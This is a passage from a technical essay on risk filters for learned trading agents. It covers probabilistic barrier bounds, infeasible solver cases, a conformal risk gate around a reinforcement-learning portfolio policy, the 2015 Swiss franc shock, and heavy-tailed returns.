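The filter is therefore a cushion rule whose multiple depends on recent volatility. With a 10% limit and an account at its peak of 100, the cushion of 10 permits an exposure of 105, so the filter never corrects an agent that cannot borrow. At a drawdown of 5%, it permits an exposure of 53. An agent with the maximum permitted exposure breaches its limit only if the portfolio falls by more than 9.5% in a day, about ten times the predicted loss. Most of this protection comes from the factor of 0.9 rather than κ. Because the multiple is highest when recent volatility is low,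 an agent can be most exposed when a shock follows a calm month.

### From one day to a year

As calculated earlier, a 5% cap on the yearly breach probability allows a daily probability of about 0.0002. The table shows how far below the mean a day's result must fall to be that rare. The yearly figures are the probability of at least one such fall in a year, if the daily probability applies every day.

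| Standard deviations below the mean | One day, Cantelli's bound | 252 days, Cantelli's bound | One day, normal returns | 252 days, normal returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 2.3% | 99.7% |
| 3.54 | 7.4% | 100% | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 92% | below 10⁻²⁰ | below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 70 | 0.02% | 5.0% | practically zero | practically zero |

In the example above, a fall of between nine and ten standard deviations would breach BRaG's limit. Such a fall practically never happens if returns are normal, but if only the mean and variance are known, the probability of one within a year could exceed 90%. Real returns lie somewhere between these extremes, and neither 20 days of data nor a 21-month backtest is enough to determine where.

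The probabilistic control barrier functions of Mestres and colleagues state the daily probability explicitly. From every safe state, the filter must choose an action for which

P(h after the step ≥ α × h before it) ≥ 1 − δ.

Checking this directly requires the full distribution of the next shock, so they derive four conditions that need less information.

One of them uses Cantelli's inequality and needs only the mean and variance. If a trading agent may risk its whole cushion each day, the expected cushion after the next day must be at least √((1 − δ)/δ) times its standard deviation. With δ at 0.0002, the factor is about 70. In the example with 1% volatility, the agent may hold 1.4 times its cushion, which is 14 for an account of 100 at its peak, while BRaG's rule permits 105. The 5% bound for the year is valid, but the agent must trade as if the asset could lose 70% in a day. The guarantee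 also fails if the variance is wrong, and returns with sufficiently heavy tails have infinite variance.

A condition based on Markov's inequality uses the expected value of the barrier function h and an upper bound on h. It is unusable at such a low δ because the expected value must be at least 99.98% of the maximum. An account that has a 10% drawdown limit and is already 1% below its peak cannot meet this condition with any ordinary trade.

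Two further conditions use samples of past shocks instead of moments. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality also requires known upper and lower limits on the shocks. The scenario approach doesn't need these limits, but the trade must be safe against every shock in a sufficiently large sample. For a single asset, limiting the yearly breach probability to 5% with 95% confidence requires about 42,000 independent daily returns, or 166 years of trading. The samples must come from the same distribution as future returns. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from past prediction errors, similarly requires past and future errors to be exchangeable.

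Mestres and colleagues compared their conditions on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor one metre wide, with a δ of 0.1 and a horizon of 20 steps. The guaranteed probability of a safe run was 12%, but the actual proportion of safe runs was much higher. When the shocks were strong enough, no action met the filter's condition. This happened at a standard deviation of 3 cm for Markov's condition, 13 cm for Hoeffding's, 16 cm for Cantelli's and 21 cm for the scenario approach. In general, the conditions with fewer safety failures ran out of permitted actions at weaker shocks. The proofs assume that shocks have the same distribution at every step, but market volatility changes from week to week.

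### A bound for the whole path

Adding up daily probabilities is wasteful, because an account usually needs many bad days to lose its cushion. Freedman's inequality, which Cosner and colleagues apply to control barrier functions, bounds the probability for the whole path. Besides the known limits on each day's variance and shortfall, it requires here that the cushion is not expected to shrink on any day. Let s be the limit on the daily shortfall, λ the starting cushion divided by s, and v the total variance over the horizon divided by s². Then

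P(breach) ≤ (v / (λ + v))^(λ + v) × e^λ.

Suppose an account of 100 may lose at most 10 from its starting value and always holds 20 worth of an asset. The asset has a daily volatility of 1%, and its daily return is never more than 5 percentage points below the expected return. The account's largest daily shortfall is then 1, so λ is 10. Its daily variance is 0.04, so v is 10.08 after 252 days. The breach probability over the year is at most 2.2%.

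The filter based on Cantelli's inequality permits an exposure of only 14 at the start, and less after every loss. Freedman's inequality allows a constant 20 with a lower breach probability, because it uses a cap on the daily shortfall and sums variances instead of daily failures. Its bound on the breach probability is 2.2% if the largest daily shortfall is 5%, 4.8% if it is 12%, and 8.1% if it is 20%. The bound is even more sensitive to the volatility estimate. Doubling the volatility to 2%, with the shortfall still capped at 5%, raises the bound to 32%.

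Freedman's inequality helps less when the cushion is expected to shrink every day. In the earlier drawdown example, where the expected cushion could shrink by up to 0.5% a day, Ville's inequality gave a bound of 72% for the year. If each day's shortfall is at most 1% of the peak and the standard deviation is 0.2%, Freedman's inequality gives 69%. Nobody can verify that a learned policy's trades never have a negative expected profit after costs. The owner can instead assume a maximum expected daily loss and subtract the yearly total from the starting cushion, which weakens the bound.

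### When no trade meets the condition

An agent within its drawdown limit can in principle always satisfy its barrier by selling everything, because cash doesn't lose value. If its quadratic program has no solution, another constraint is usually the cause.

The portfolio weights in Li and colleagues' system always sum to one across the ten stocks, so the controller can't move money into cash. If every stock has a daily volatility of 3% and the pairwise correlations are 0.8, the lowest-volatility portfolio still has a daily volatility of 2.7%. The volatility cap in the 2021–22 test was never above 1.5%. In such a market, which is the kind the cap was meant for, the system raises the cap step by step until the solver finds a portfolio or a stopping rule applies.

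BRaG can hold cash, but it caps how many shares of each stock it can trade in a day. Suppose an account is fully invested at its peak of 100, with a 10% loss limit, and falls 4% after a calm month. The cushion shrinks from 10 to 6, and the predicted daily loss rises from about 1% to 1.5%. The filter now permits an exposure of only 40, so the agent must sell 56 of its 96 in one day. If the cap allows it to sell only 20, no permitted trade satisfies the condition.

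Once drawdown exceeds the limit, h is negative and the condition becomes harder to meet, because it requires the excess to shrink by at least a tenth every day. Selling everything fails the condition too, since the value of an account in cash doesn't change. A solution then exists only if some stock has a positive predicted return even after subtracting κσ. Orra and colleagues do not describe a fallback for this case. A simple one would be to sell as much as the cap allows and then stop trading.

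Tail-Safe uses slack variables so that the solver can return a trade even when the barrier conditions can't all be met. Whether slack appears only in those cases depends on the penalty ρ. Take a filter that should limit exposure to 40, and an agent that proposes 150. The program minimises

½(u − 150)² + ρζ, subject to u ≤ 40 + ζ.

If ρ is at least 110, the solver returns an exposure of 40 with no slack. If ρ is 50, it returns 100 with a slack of 60, although a safe trade was available. For a proposal of 1,000, ρ would have to be at least 960 to keep the slack at zero. So a penalty that works for ordinary trades can fail when the network proposes an extreme one. An implementer can avoid this by first checking whether a trade with zero slack exists and using slack only if it doesn't.

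The safety margin can itself leave the program without a solution. Zhang's theorem uses the same bound w̄ on the prediction error for every trade. If an agent may hold up to $100 of an asset whose return can differ from its prediction by up to 5 percentage points, w̄ is $5. With α at 0.5, the predicted cushion must be at least half the present cushion plus $5. Holding cash, though safe, fails this condition whenever the cushion is below $10. A margin proportional to the position, as in drawdown modulation, avoids the problem.

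An options hedger cannot make itself safe by selling everything, because it still owes money on the options it sold. Tail-Safe's limits on trading speed and on distance from the target hedge can also conflict with its barriers. Zhang proves that tightening these limits early enough keeps the program solvable at the next step, but only if prediction errors are bounded and the current position has some room to spare. Tightening a limit never allows additional trades that same day, so it helps only if earlier tightening has kept positions small.

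Zhang describes cases without a solution as rare and specifies how to handle them. Any positive slack counts as an incident, which reduces the agent's reward in training and alerts the staff who oversee the model. Repeated incidents freeze the agent's trade size. If the solver fails or takes too long, the system falls back on the baseline hedger, which also relies on a quadratic program. These rules help people notice and investigate a failure, but the proof still does not cover it. Freezing trade size can prolong the danger if the existing position is the problem.

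### What Tail-Safe's synthetic markets leave out

Zhang generates index prices from a model whose volatility depends on the date and the index level, and which is fitted to option prices. A simulator with an order book and other trading agents then executes the hedger's orders. The stress tests change the pattern of option prices, the correlation between the index and its volatility, the market impact of trades, and the time until the options expire.

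Like geometric Brownian motion, the simulated index never jumps, so the tests don't cover losses from price gaps. Zhang notes that his simulated markets also lack news, sudden changes in market behaviour and limits on borrowing shares.

Simulated execution is also simpler than execution on a real exchange. It leaves out hidden orders, competition between exchanges, and traders who know more than the hedger or try to manipulate it. In the simulation, market impact grows in proportion to trade size, but in a real sell-off buyers may withdraw altogether.

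The safety theorem assumes that prediction error has a maximum, w̄. Strictly speaking, even the simulator violates this assumption, because its random shocks are normally distributed and so have no maximum size. Shocks large enough to matter are too rare to appear in any test. Zhang proposes replaying historical market data next, which would show how often prediction errors on real prices exceed a chosen w̄.

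## A calibrated gate between a learned policy and the market

Conformal prediction replaces the known maximum error in Zhang's proof with a threshold that past errors rarely exceeded. *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi, 2026) builds such a threshold into a gate that checks every trade a reinforcement-learning policy proposes. No trade broke the gate's rule in five years of test data, but the rule does not limit drawdown.

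### Ranking past errors

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s (*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, 2026). Suppose a model forecasts a fund's daily return, and its last nine errors, sorted by size, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points. If the errors are exchangeable and there are no ties, the next error is as likely as any of these nine to be the largest of the ten, as with record daily losses. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than 2.3 points. If the next forecast is a gain of 0.1%, the 90% prediction set runs from −2.2% to 2.4%. An 80% set uses the second-largest of the nine errors, 1.4 points.

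With n past errors and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine errors and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the rank is ten, so no finite threshold exists.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) emphasise in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. A poor model makes large errors, so its prediction set is wide. But the 90% coverage is an average over all the past samples that might have occurred. For a particular sample of 60 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about four percentage points.

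The coverage guarantee is also an average over different kinds of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of prediction sets that always cover a group making up 90% of cases and never cover the other 10%. Similarly, 90% prediction sets for market returns could cover every ordinary day and miss every crisis day.

### From the day's news to a set of returns

Zarei and colleagues' system divides an account between cash and nine funds, each holding US shares from one sector, such as energy or technology. It cannot borrow or sell short. Every day a language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, reads up to 20 news items and fills in a form with scores from 0 to 1. The scores rate the severity and uncertainty of the news; the risks to liquidity, the economy and company earnings; the effect on each sector; and the model's confidence. The language model does not forecast returns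 or choose trades.

Fixed formulas turn these scores into the centre m and shape matrix Σ of an ellipsoid of possible next-day returns. Σ starts from the covariance matrix of returns over the past 252 trading days. Bad news moves the centre towards losses by at most four percentage points for any sector and can multiply a sector's assumed volatility by up to 2.2. Zarei and colleagues chose the constants by judgement and kept them fixed throughout the tests.

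Past errors determine the size of the ellipsoid. The error on a day with actual returns r is

e = √((r − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − m)),

which is the distance from the centre, adjusted for volatility and correlation. The ellipsoid contains all returns within a distance ρ of the centre, where ρ is the conformal threshold for 90% coverage. Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, had proposed sizing ellipsoids this way for worst-case decisions.

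The system uses news scores to sort days into seven buckets, such as liquidity stress or calm, and ranks only errors from the current day's bucket. It looks back over 504 trading days. If the bucket contains fewer than 60 of those days, the system ranks the errors from all buckets together.

### The worst loss and the budget

Let w list the shares of the account in the nine funds. The largest loss over the ellipsoid, as a share of the account, is

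L(w) = −wᵀm + ρ √(wᵀΣw).

The first term is the loss at the centre. The square root is the portfolio's standard deviation under Σ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a return within distance ρ of the centre can add at most ρ standard deviations to the loss. Suppose the centre is −1% for every sector, a fully invested portfolio has a daily standard deviation of 1.2%, and ρ is 3.8. The worst loss is then 1% + 3.8 × 1.2%, or about 5.6%. Moving about 19% of the account into cash would reduce it to a budget of 4.5%.

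If the next day's returns fall inside the ellipsoid, no portfolio can lose more than its own L(w), apart from trading costs. The coverage guarantee therefore holds even if the policy uses the ellipsoid to choose its portfolio. The 8% breach probability calculated earlier for drawdown modulation lacked this property.

The budget for the day is the largest of three numbers:

- 2% of the account;
- a reference loss, which is the smaller of the equal-weight portfolio's worst loss and 1.08 times a defensive portfolio's, multiplied by a factor that falls from 0.95 to 0.70 as the news worsens;
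- 1.03 times the worst loss, under today's ellipsoid, of the portfolio inherited from the day before.

Zarei and colleagues call the ellipsoid and the budget together a certificate. It applies to a single day and, unlike a barrier certificate, does not bound the breach probability over a longer horizon.

The system first raises the cash holding if the news is bad. If the worst loss is then within the budget, the trade runs unchanged. Otherwise, a solver finds the portfolio nearest to the proposal that stays within the budget, a turnover limit and a 25% cap on annual volatility, with a slight preference for staying near the existing holdings. The volatility cap applies only on days when the gate intervenes. Quadratic-program filters make the same kind of correction, but the worst-loss formula here requires a second-order cone program.

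The inherited portfolio always fits the budget and requires no trading, so the solver can fail only if the volatility cap rules that portfolio out or the calculation goes wrong. When no solution exists, a fallback ladder multiplies the budget by 1.25, then 1.5, then 2, while loosening the turnover and volatility limits. If that fails, the account moves to a preset mix of cash, consumer staples, utilities and healthcare. The system therefore allows a larger loss when there are no permitted trades. An all-cash account would satisfy the original budget, but the turnover limit lets the solver move at most a quarter of the account into cash in one day.

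### Results from 2019 to 2023

For each year from 2019 to 2023, Zarei and colleagues trained the policy on the previous four years of data and tested it on that year. The policy received the news scores as inputs, and its training reward included a penalty for exceeding the budget. The tests covered 1,256 trading days and charged 0.1% of the value of each trade. The table gives averages over the five years, except for the counts of violations. The Sharpe ratio is return per unit of volatility.

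| Version | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Days in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 12.7% | 1.13 | 51 |
| Gate | 11.7% | 1.09 | 0 |
| Solver runs every day | 10.9% | 1.04 | 0 |

In a statistical test on the 51 days, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁵. But the gate enforces the same inequality that defines a violation, so a count near zero was expected. The count also shows that the fallback ladder never left the account above its original budget.

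The evidence on returns is weaker. Zarei and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in average return (p = 0.175) or Sharpe ratio (p = 0.493) between the gated and ungated policies. They note that this does not show that returns are equal, and they do not claim that the gate improves financial performance.

The gate changed 77.9% of proposals in 2020, about 197 trades, but only 1.6% in 2023. Over all five years it changed about 21%, although the ungated policy was in violation on only 4% of days. The most likely reason is the third part of the budget. An account that already holds a risky portfolio gets a larger budget the next day, so the ungated account could make trades that would have been over the limit for the gated account, which had safer holdings.

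Zarei and colleagues also tested three replacements for the language model's scores: neutral scores, the same scores in shuffled order, and counts of negative financial words. The resulting portfolios violated the original certificate on 4.0% to 4.5% of days. They take this as evidence that the timing and context of the news matter. However, a gate built on different scores enforces a different budget, so its portfolios will sometimes exceed the original one. The comparison doesn't test which scores best predict losses. Average returns were between 11.6% and 11.8% for all four versions, and Sharpe ratios were 1.08 or 1.09.

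### Violating a certificate and breaching a loss limit

An account violates its certificate when its portfolio's calculated worst loss exceeds that day's budget, whether or not it then loses money. It breaches a loss limit when its actual value falls below the floor. Either can happen without the other, as simple portfolios in the same tests show. Turnover here is the average share of the account traded per day.

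| Portfolio | Turnover | Days in violation | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.56% | 0% | 36.9% |
| Equal weight with solver | 0.91% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Inverse volatility | 3.28% | 0.20% | 36.0% |
| Inverse volatility with solver | 3.48% | 0% | 36.4% |
| Momentum | 33.81% | 23.48% | 45.0% |
| Momentum with solver | 25.53% | 0.10% | 41.7% |

The equal-weight portfolio never violated its certificate, yet its drawdown was more than three times a 10% limit. Adding the solver made that drawdown slightly worse. The inverse-volatility portfolio, which holds more of the less volatile sectors, had a few violations and a slightly smaller drawdown than equal weight. Zarei and colleagues conclude from the equal-weight result that their system should be judged by whether it corrects unsafe proposals, not by whether it beats every simple portfolio. They list no maximum drawdown for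 the gated policy.

Equal weight had no violations because the budget always allows 1.03 times the worst loss of the previous day's portfolio, and an investor who restores the same weights every day holds that same portfolio. A portfolio entirely in energy shares would pass for the same reason. If volatility doubles overnight, the existing portfolio's worst loss roughly doubles, and so does its budget. Violations in these tests mostly measure how abruptly a strategy moves into riskier positions, which is why momentum, which had by far the highest turnover, also had by far the most violations.

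The formula allows risk to build up gradually. If the ellipsoid stays the same and a sufficiently risky portfolio exists, a policy can double its worst loss in 24 trading days without a violation by raising it 3% a day.

The certificate also does not depend on past losses, because its calculation includes neither the account's peak nor its cushion. The budget never drops below 2% of the current account value, so six consecutive losses of 2% would produce a drawdown of 11.4% without a violation.

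If the gate used the cushion instead of the budget, it would become a form of drawdown modulation, with the ellipsoid as the support set. The probability of a breach over a year would then be at most the probability that returns fall outside the ellipsoid on at least one day that year.

### How often returns fall outside the set

With 90% coverage, returns fall outside the ellipsoid on about 25 trading days a year. Most of those days need not bring a large loss, since returns can also fall outside it because of gains or unusual combinations of sector returns that barely affect the portfolio. If returns were normally distributed and the ellipsoid had the right centre and shape, a 90% set for nine funds would have a radius of 3.83, and a fixed portfolio would lose more than its calculated worst loss on about one day in 15,600. But conformal prediction does not assume normal returns, and its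 guarantee allows losses larger than the calculated worst loss on up to 10% of days.

Even the 90% depends on exchangeability, which daily returns lack. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes approximate exchangeability within each two-year bucket and does not remove changes in market behaviour. They do not report how often actual returns fell inside their ellipsoids, which would test the calibration most directly.

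Dependence between days may do little harm by itself. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) studies processes whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time and whose memory fades. In its simulated example, the loss of coverage is roughly proportional to the length of the memory and inversely proportional to the number of past errors. A crisis is a harder problem because the statistical behaviour changes.

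Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, measured the effect on the S&P 500 with a simpler method, which ranks the 60 most recent errors. Their 95% sets covered 95.2% of returns from January 2019 to May 2025, but only 80% from February to April 2020, with 11 misses in 55 days instead of the expected three or so. Over the full sample, returns fell below the set 49 times, compared with the 36 expected if misses were split evenly between gains and losses.

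Sorting days into buckets is meant to prevent such failures, and with exchangeable data it would give each bucket its own 90% guarantee. But a bucket with fewer than 60 days in the two-year window (12% of the total) has to use the pooled errors, and the first weeks of an unusual crisis are likely to fall into such a bucket. The pooled threshold could fail to cover the errors on most of those days and still have 90% coverage overall.

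A guarantee for a whole year needs more data. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) gives two methods for tracking a moving system, one of which divides the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that this division can make the sets too large. Covering all 252 trading days with 90% probability this way requires a daily miss rate of at most 0.04%. At that rate, a finite threshold requires at least 2,519 past errors, while Zarei and colleagues' window contains 504.

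The other method ranks the largest error from each past run of the system. If the runs are calendar years, nine are enough, because the tenth has a 10% chance of containing the largest error of all ten. With a budget equal to the cushion, the method would cap the breach probability at 10% a year. It requires whole years to be exchangeable, and it makes the ellipsoid large enough to cover the worst day in nine years.

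### Test years inside the training data

The language model's training data is another problem for the tests. According to Meta, which developed Llama 3, the data for the 8-billion-parameter version runs to March 2023, so it overlaps with the first 51 of the 60 test months. When the model scored the news of February 2020, it might have drawn on later articles about the crash that followed. The prompt included the date, but also an instruction to use only the news provided.

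Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, demonstrated such recall in a larger Llama model. They gave it only a company's name, stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose about 318%, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to a rise. Its tendency to answer as if it recalled the outcome almost disappeared for dates after its training data ended. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, found signs of the same bias in trading tests with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a range that includes the size Zarei and colleagues used.

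Nobody has shown that recall affected the news scores in this system. If it did, the ellipsoids would have reflected a crash earlier or more accurately than they could in live trading. Recall would also undermine the calibration, because the model would score live news without the hindsight it had when scoring the past days used to set the threshold.

Only April to December 2023 is free of this problem. The gate changed about four trades in all of 2023, so the tests provide almost no evidence of how it would perform in a crisis that the language model's training data does not cover.

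## The Swiss franc shock of January 2015

A support set or volatility estimate based on past prices depends on the policies in force at the time. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank (SNB), Switzerland's central bank, ended a policy that had kept the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc unusually stable. Within minutes the euro lost more than a fifth of its value in francs, and many leveraged traders ended the day owing money to their brokers.

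### Forty-five minutes without quotes

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs and promised to buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency to do so. Its chairman, Thomas Jordan, repeated the promise on 18 December 2014. Four weeks later, at 9:30 London time on 15 January, the bank dropped the minimum rate with immediate effect. In *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates*, Jordan (2015) explained that the euro had fallen against the dollar and taken the franc down with it, so the policy was no longer justified. In April, he added in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* that only permanent purchases of rapidly increasing size could have kept the rate at 1.20.

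In *Judgment Day*, Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2019) reconstruct the morning from the records of EBS, the main electronic platform on which dealers traded francs. The platform held orders to buy more than 450 million euros, which they presume came mostly from the SNB. These orders disappeared 15 seconds before the announcement. The price stayed near 1.20 until 44 seconds after it, then fell so fast that several times in the next minute the platform had no buyers of euros for seconds at a time. Large buy orders, presumably from the SNB, returned only after 9:53.

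The franc rose as much as 41% against the euro, according to Bloomberg's *Alpari's Hobbled U.K. Unit Unable to Find Buyer After Franc Rout*, so the euro lost as much as 29% of its value in francs. The European Central Bank's daily reference rate fell less, from 1.201 to 1.028 francs per euro, or 14.4%.

Customers of the American broker FXCM could not sell as the rate fell. According to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2016), filed by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, the rate dropped to 1.1659 within seconds and triggered FXCM's safeguards against faulty prices, which stopped clients from receiving quotes and closing positions. By the time FXCM reset the safeguards nearly 45 minutes later, the rate had been as low as 1.0120. A safety filter that relied on selling would have been useless during that time, however quickly it computed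 its trades.

FXCM's clients owed it $225 million after the shock, and the firm needed a $300 million emergency loan, as CNN Money (2015) reported. The British broker IG lost nearly $50 million, according to Fortune (2015). At Alpari UK, another British broker, most clients lost more than their accounts held. Alpari (2015) said it had to cover whatever they could not pay, which made it insolvent.

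### What the calm years suggested the day before

Three days after the shock, Danielsson published the forecasts that six standard methods would have given for 15 January in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015). The table uses figures from the accompanying web page of the same title (Models and Risk, 2015). The second column shows each method's forecast of the loss on a €1,000 position that would be exceeded on only 1% of days. The actual loss was about €144.

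| Method | 1% loss forecast | Implied frequency of such a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of the past 1,000 days | €14.04 | not calculable |
| Normal distribution, equal weights | €11.42 | once in 10²¹⁷ years |
| Normal distribution, recent days weighted more | €1.59 | too rare to calculate |
| Normal GARCH, a model of changing volatility | €1.71 | too rare to calculate |
| GARCH with Student-t shocks | €2.10 | once in 14 million years |
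| Extreme value theory | €13.90 | once in 109 years |

Danielsson's article gives 2.1 million years instead of 14 million for the Student-t model, which makes little practical difference. The methods that react fastest to recent data gave the lowest risk forecasts, because they estimate risk from recent price movements and the SNB's purchases had suppressed those movements. After the shock, the same models greatly overstated the risk, although the gap between the official price and the market's price had closed. An agent that relied on them would have held its largest position before the jump and its smallest afterwards.

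The forecast of €1.59 corresponds to a daily volatility of 0.07%, so the fall was more than 200 standard deviations. The most cautious filter described earlier uses Cantelli's inequality and requires a cushion of 70 standard deviations to keep the yearly breach probability below 5%. With a 10% loss limit and an account at its peak value of 100, this filter would have allowed the agent to hold euros worth 209. The agent would have lost 30, three times its limit.

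A support set would have done even worse. The same tables imply that the euro's worst daily fall in the previous 500 trading days was between 1.0% and 1.3%. Suppose an agent trades from an account in francs, assumes that the euro can't fall more than 1.3% in a day, and follows drawdown modulation with a 10% limit. When the account is at its peak of 100, the agent may hold 769 worth of euros. It would have lost 111 at the reference rate and owed its broker 11. At the day's lowest price, it would have owed 124.

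Assuming exchangeability, one could at least have calculated from 500 past days that the chance of a record fall in the next 252 was 252/752, or about one in three. But exchangeability alone gives no information about the size of a record fall, and this one was at least eleven times the previous record.

The SNB's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, disputed that the jump was unforeseeable. *SNB's Danthine* quotes him as calling the end of the minimum rate "absolutely certain". The timing was much harder to predict. Breedon and colleagues cite two studies of option prices that found a low probability of the policy ending and one that found a probability approaching 50%. An owner could have asked where the euro would trade without the SNB's support and sized the agent's position for that price, but calculations from the daily returns alone would not have shown a need to do so.

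### Heavy tails and the tail index

Even without a central bank, large price moves are far more common than a normal distribution predicts. A return distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a loss greater than x falls only as a power of x:

P(loss > x) ≈ K / x^α for large x.

The exponent α is the tail index, and K sets the scale. With an index of 3, a loss twice as large is one eighth as likely. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, a 10% daily loss is about 10¹⁷ times less likely than a 5% loss.

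The kth moment of the loss, which is the average of its kth power, is finite only if k is below the index α. With an index of 3, the variance is finite but the third and all higher moments are infinite. The variance is harder to estimate when the fourth moment is infinite. For independent returns with this index, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four.

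Most estimates of the tail index for US share indices are near 3. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, estimate that the tail index of daily S&P 500 losses moved between 2.4 and 4.5 from 1990 to 2026, with a typical value of 3.3, but their test cannot rule out that the true value was constant. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) gives 2.5 for the S&P 500, and *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) gives values close to 3 for the Dow Jones from 1985 to 2025.

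Tail index estimates vary more for single shares. In *Systemic Risk and Default Cascades in Global Equity Markets* (2026), they range from 1.5 for the Brazilian retailer Americanas to 4.8 for Tesla. Tesla can have a high index despite being volatile because the index describes the shape of the tail, not the size of a typical move. For some emerging-market currencies, *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) cites confidence intervals that include values below 2, so even the variance may be infinite.

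Bitcoin may have no tail index. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) finds power-law tails in the S&P 500 and its member shares but not in Bitcoin. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) also rejects a power law for Bitcoin's daily returns whenever the sample contains enough extreme days. Neither result shows that Bitcoin is safe, because a tail can be much heavier than a normal distribution's without following a power law.

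Small errors in the tail index cause large errors in the estimated probability of rare events, which motivates the cautious estimators in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026). If an owner knows how often losses exceed some threshold and extrapolates to losses ten times as large, a tail index of 2.4 gives a probability 126 times as high as a tail index of 4.5. Both values lie within Li and Peng's range for the same share index. Updating the estimates helps only partly. In the 2008–09 crisis, losses that should have exceeded the forecast on 1% of days did so on 10.7% of days when the forecast was fixed and 4.8% when it was updated.

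### Certificates with an infinite expectation

The power certificate for repeated bets requires the expected value of the wealth multiplier raised to the power −λ to be at most 1. With leverage of three, an asset return R multiplies wealth by 1 + 3R. If the asset loses a third of its value, the multiplier is zero and its negative power is infinite. After a larger fall, the multiplier is negative, and a fractional power of a negative number is not a real number. If falls this large have any chance of occurring, the expectation is infinite or undefined, and the certificate gives no bound. This happens even without a heavy tail, for example when the asset price follows geometric Brownian motion and the agent borrows and trades once a day.

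Heavy tails can also make the expectation infinite without leverage. Suppose the logarithm of an asset's price changes each day by an amount with a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. For an agent that holds only this asset, the expectation is infinite for every positive λ. Holding some cash keeps it finite, because the multiplier can then never fall below the share in cash. With half the account in cash and λ = 10.32, the value from the earlier betting example, a total loss on the asset enters the expectation as about 1,280, weighted by its probability, instead of infinity. The certificate can then hold only if the probability of such a loss is below roughly one in a thousand per period.

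An agent is unlikely to detect an infinite expectation from its data. A solver that estimates the expectation from past returns gets a finite average as long as none of those returns would have ruined the account. An agent that held eight times its wealth in euros would have lost about a tenth of its wealth on the worst of the 500 days before the shock, so its estimate from those days would have been finite.

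Capping the danger score at 1 solves the mathematical problem, because a bounded score always has a finite expectation. The capped score still works as a barrier certificate, which only needs a score of at least 1 in states that breach the loss limit. Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, use the same idea for machines whose state jumps at random on contact with an object, such as a robot dribbling a ball. Their proof freezes the score once it reaches a set level. They still require the expected score after each jump to be finite and no higher than the score before the jump, so the designer must know the distribution of the jumps.

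A capped score rarely remains a supermartingale in a market, though. For an account far above its floor, the score may be one in a million. If a sudden breach has a one-in-ten-thousand chance that day, the expected score at the end of the day is at least one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase. The bound then needs the daily allowance c and a finite horizon.

### The gap risk of a cushion rule

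If an agent resets its exposure to m times its cushion at each trade, it breaches its limit only if the asset falls by more than 1/m before the next trade. Ignoring interest and costs, an asset return of R between trades multiplies the cushion by 1 + mR, so smaller falls shrink the cushion but never exhaust it, however many there are. The risk of a single larger fall is called gap risk. If such a fall has probability p in each period and the periods are independent, the probability of a breach within N periods is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the periods are not independent, the probability is still at most Np.

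With a tail index of α, p is proportional to m^α, so doubling m multiplies a small breach probability by 2^α, which is 8 when α = 3. At the two ends of Li and Peng's range, the factors are 5 and 23.

Take daily returns with mean zero, a volatility σ of 1% and a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3. The daily probability has an exact formula:

p = (1/π) × [arctan(mσ) − mσ / (1 + m²σ²)] ≈ 0.21 × (mσ)³.

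For m = 10, a 10% fall causes a breach, and p is 0.00021, or about one day in 4,800. The table shows the breach probability over 252 days.

| Multiple | Fall that causes a breach | Student-t returns | Normal returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 40% | 0.08% | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 5 | 20% | 0.7% | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| 10 | 10% | 5.1% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 20 | 5% | 34% | 0.007% |

Both distributions have the same mean and volatility, yet at a multiple of 10 the breach probabilities they imply differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. Because of the cubic relationship, the agent can cut the breach probability from 5% to 1% by lowering its multiple only from 10 to about 5.7.

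The size of the breach also depends on the index. With an index of 3, falls beyond 1/m average about 1.5/m, so an agent in breach ends up, on average, about half a cushion below its floor. If the limit is 10% and the account was at its peak before the fall, the average drawdown is about 15%.

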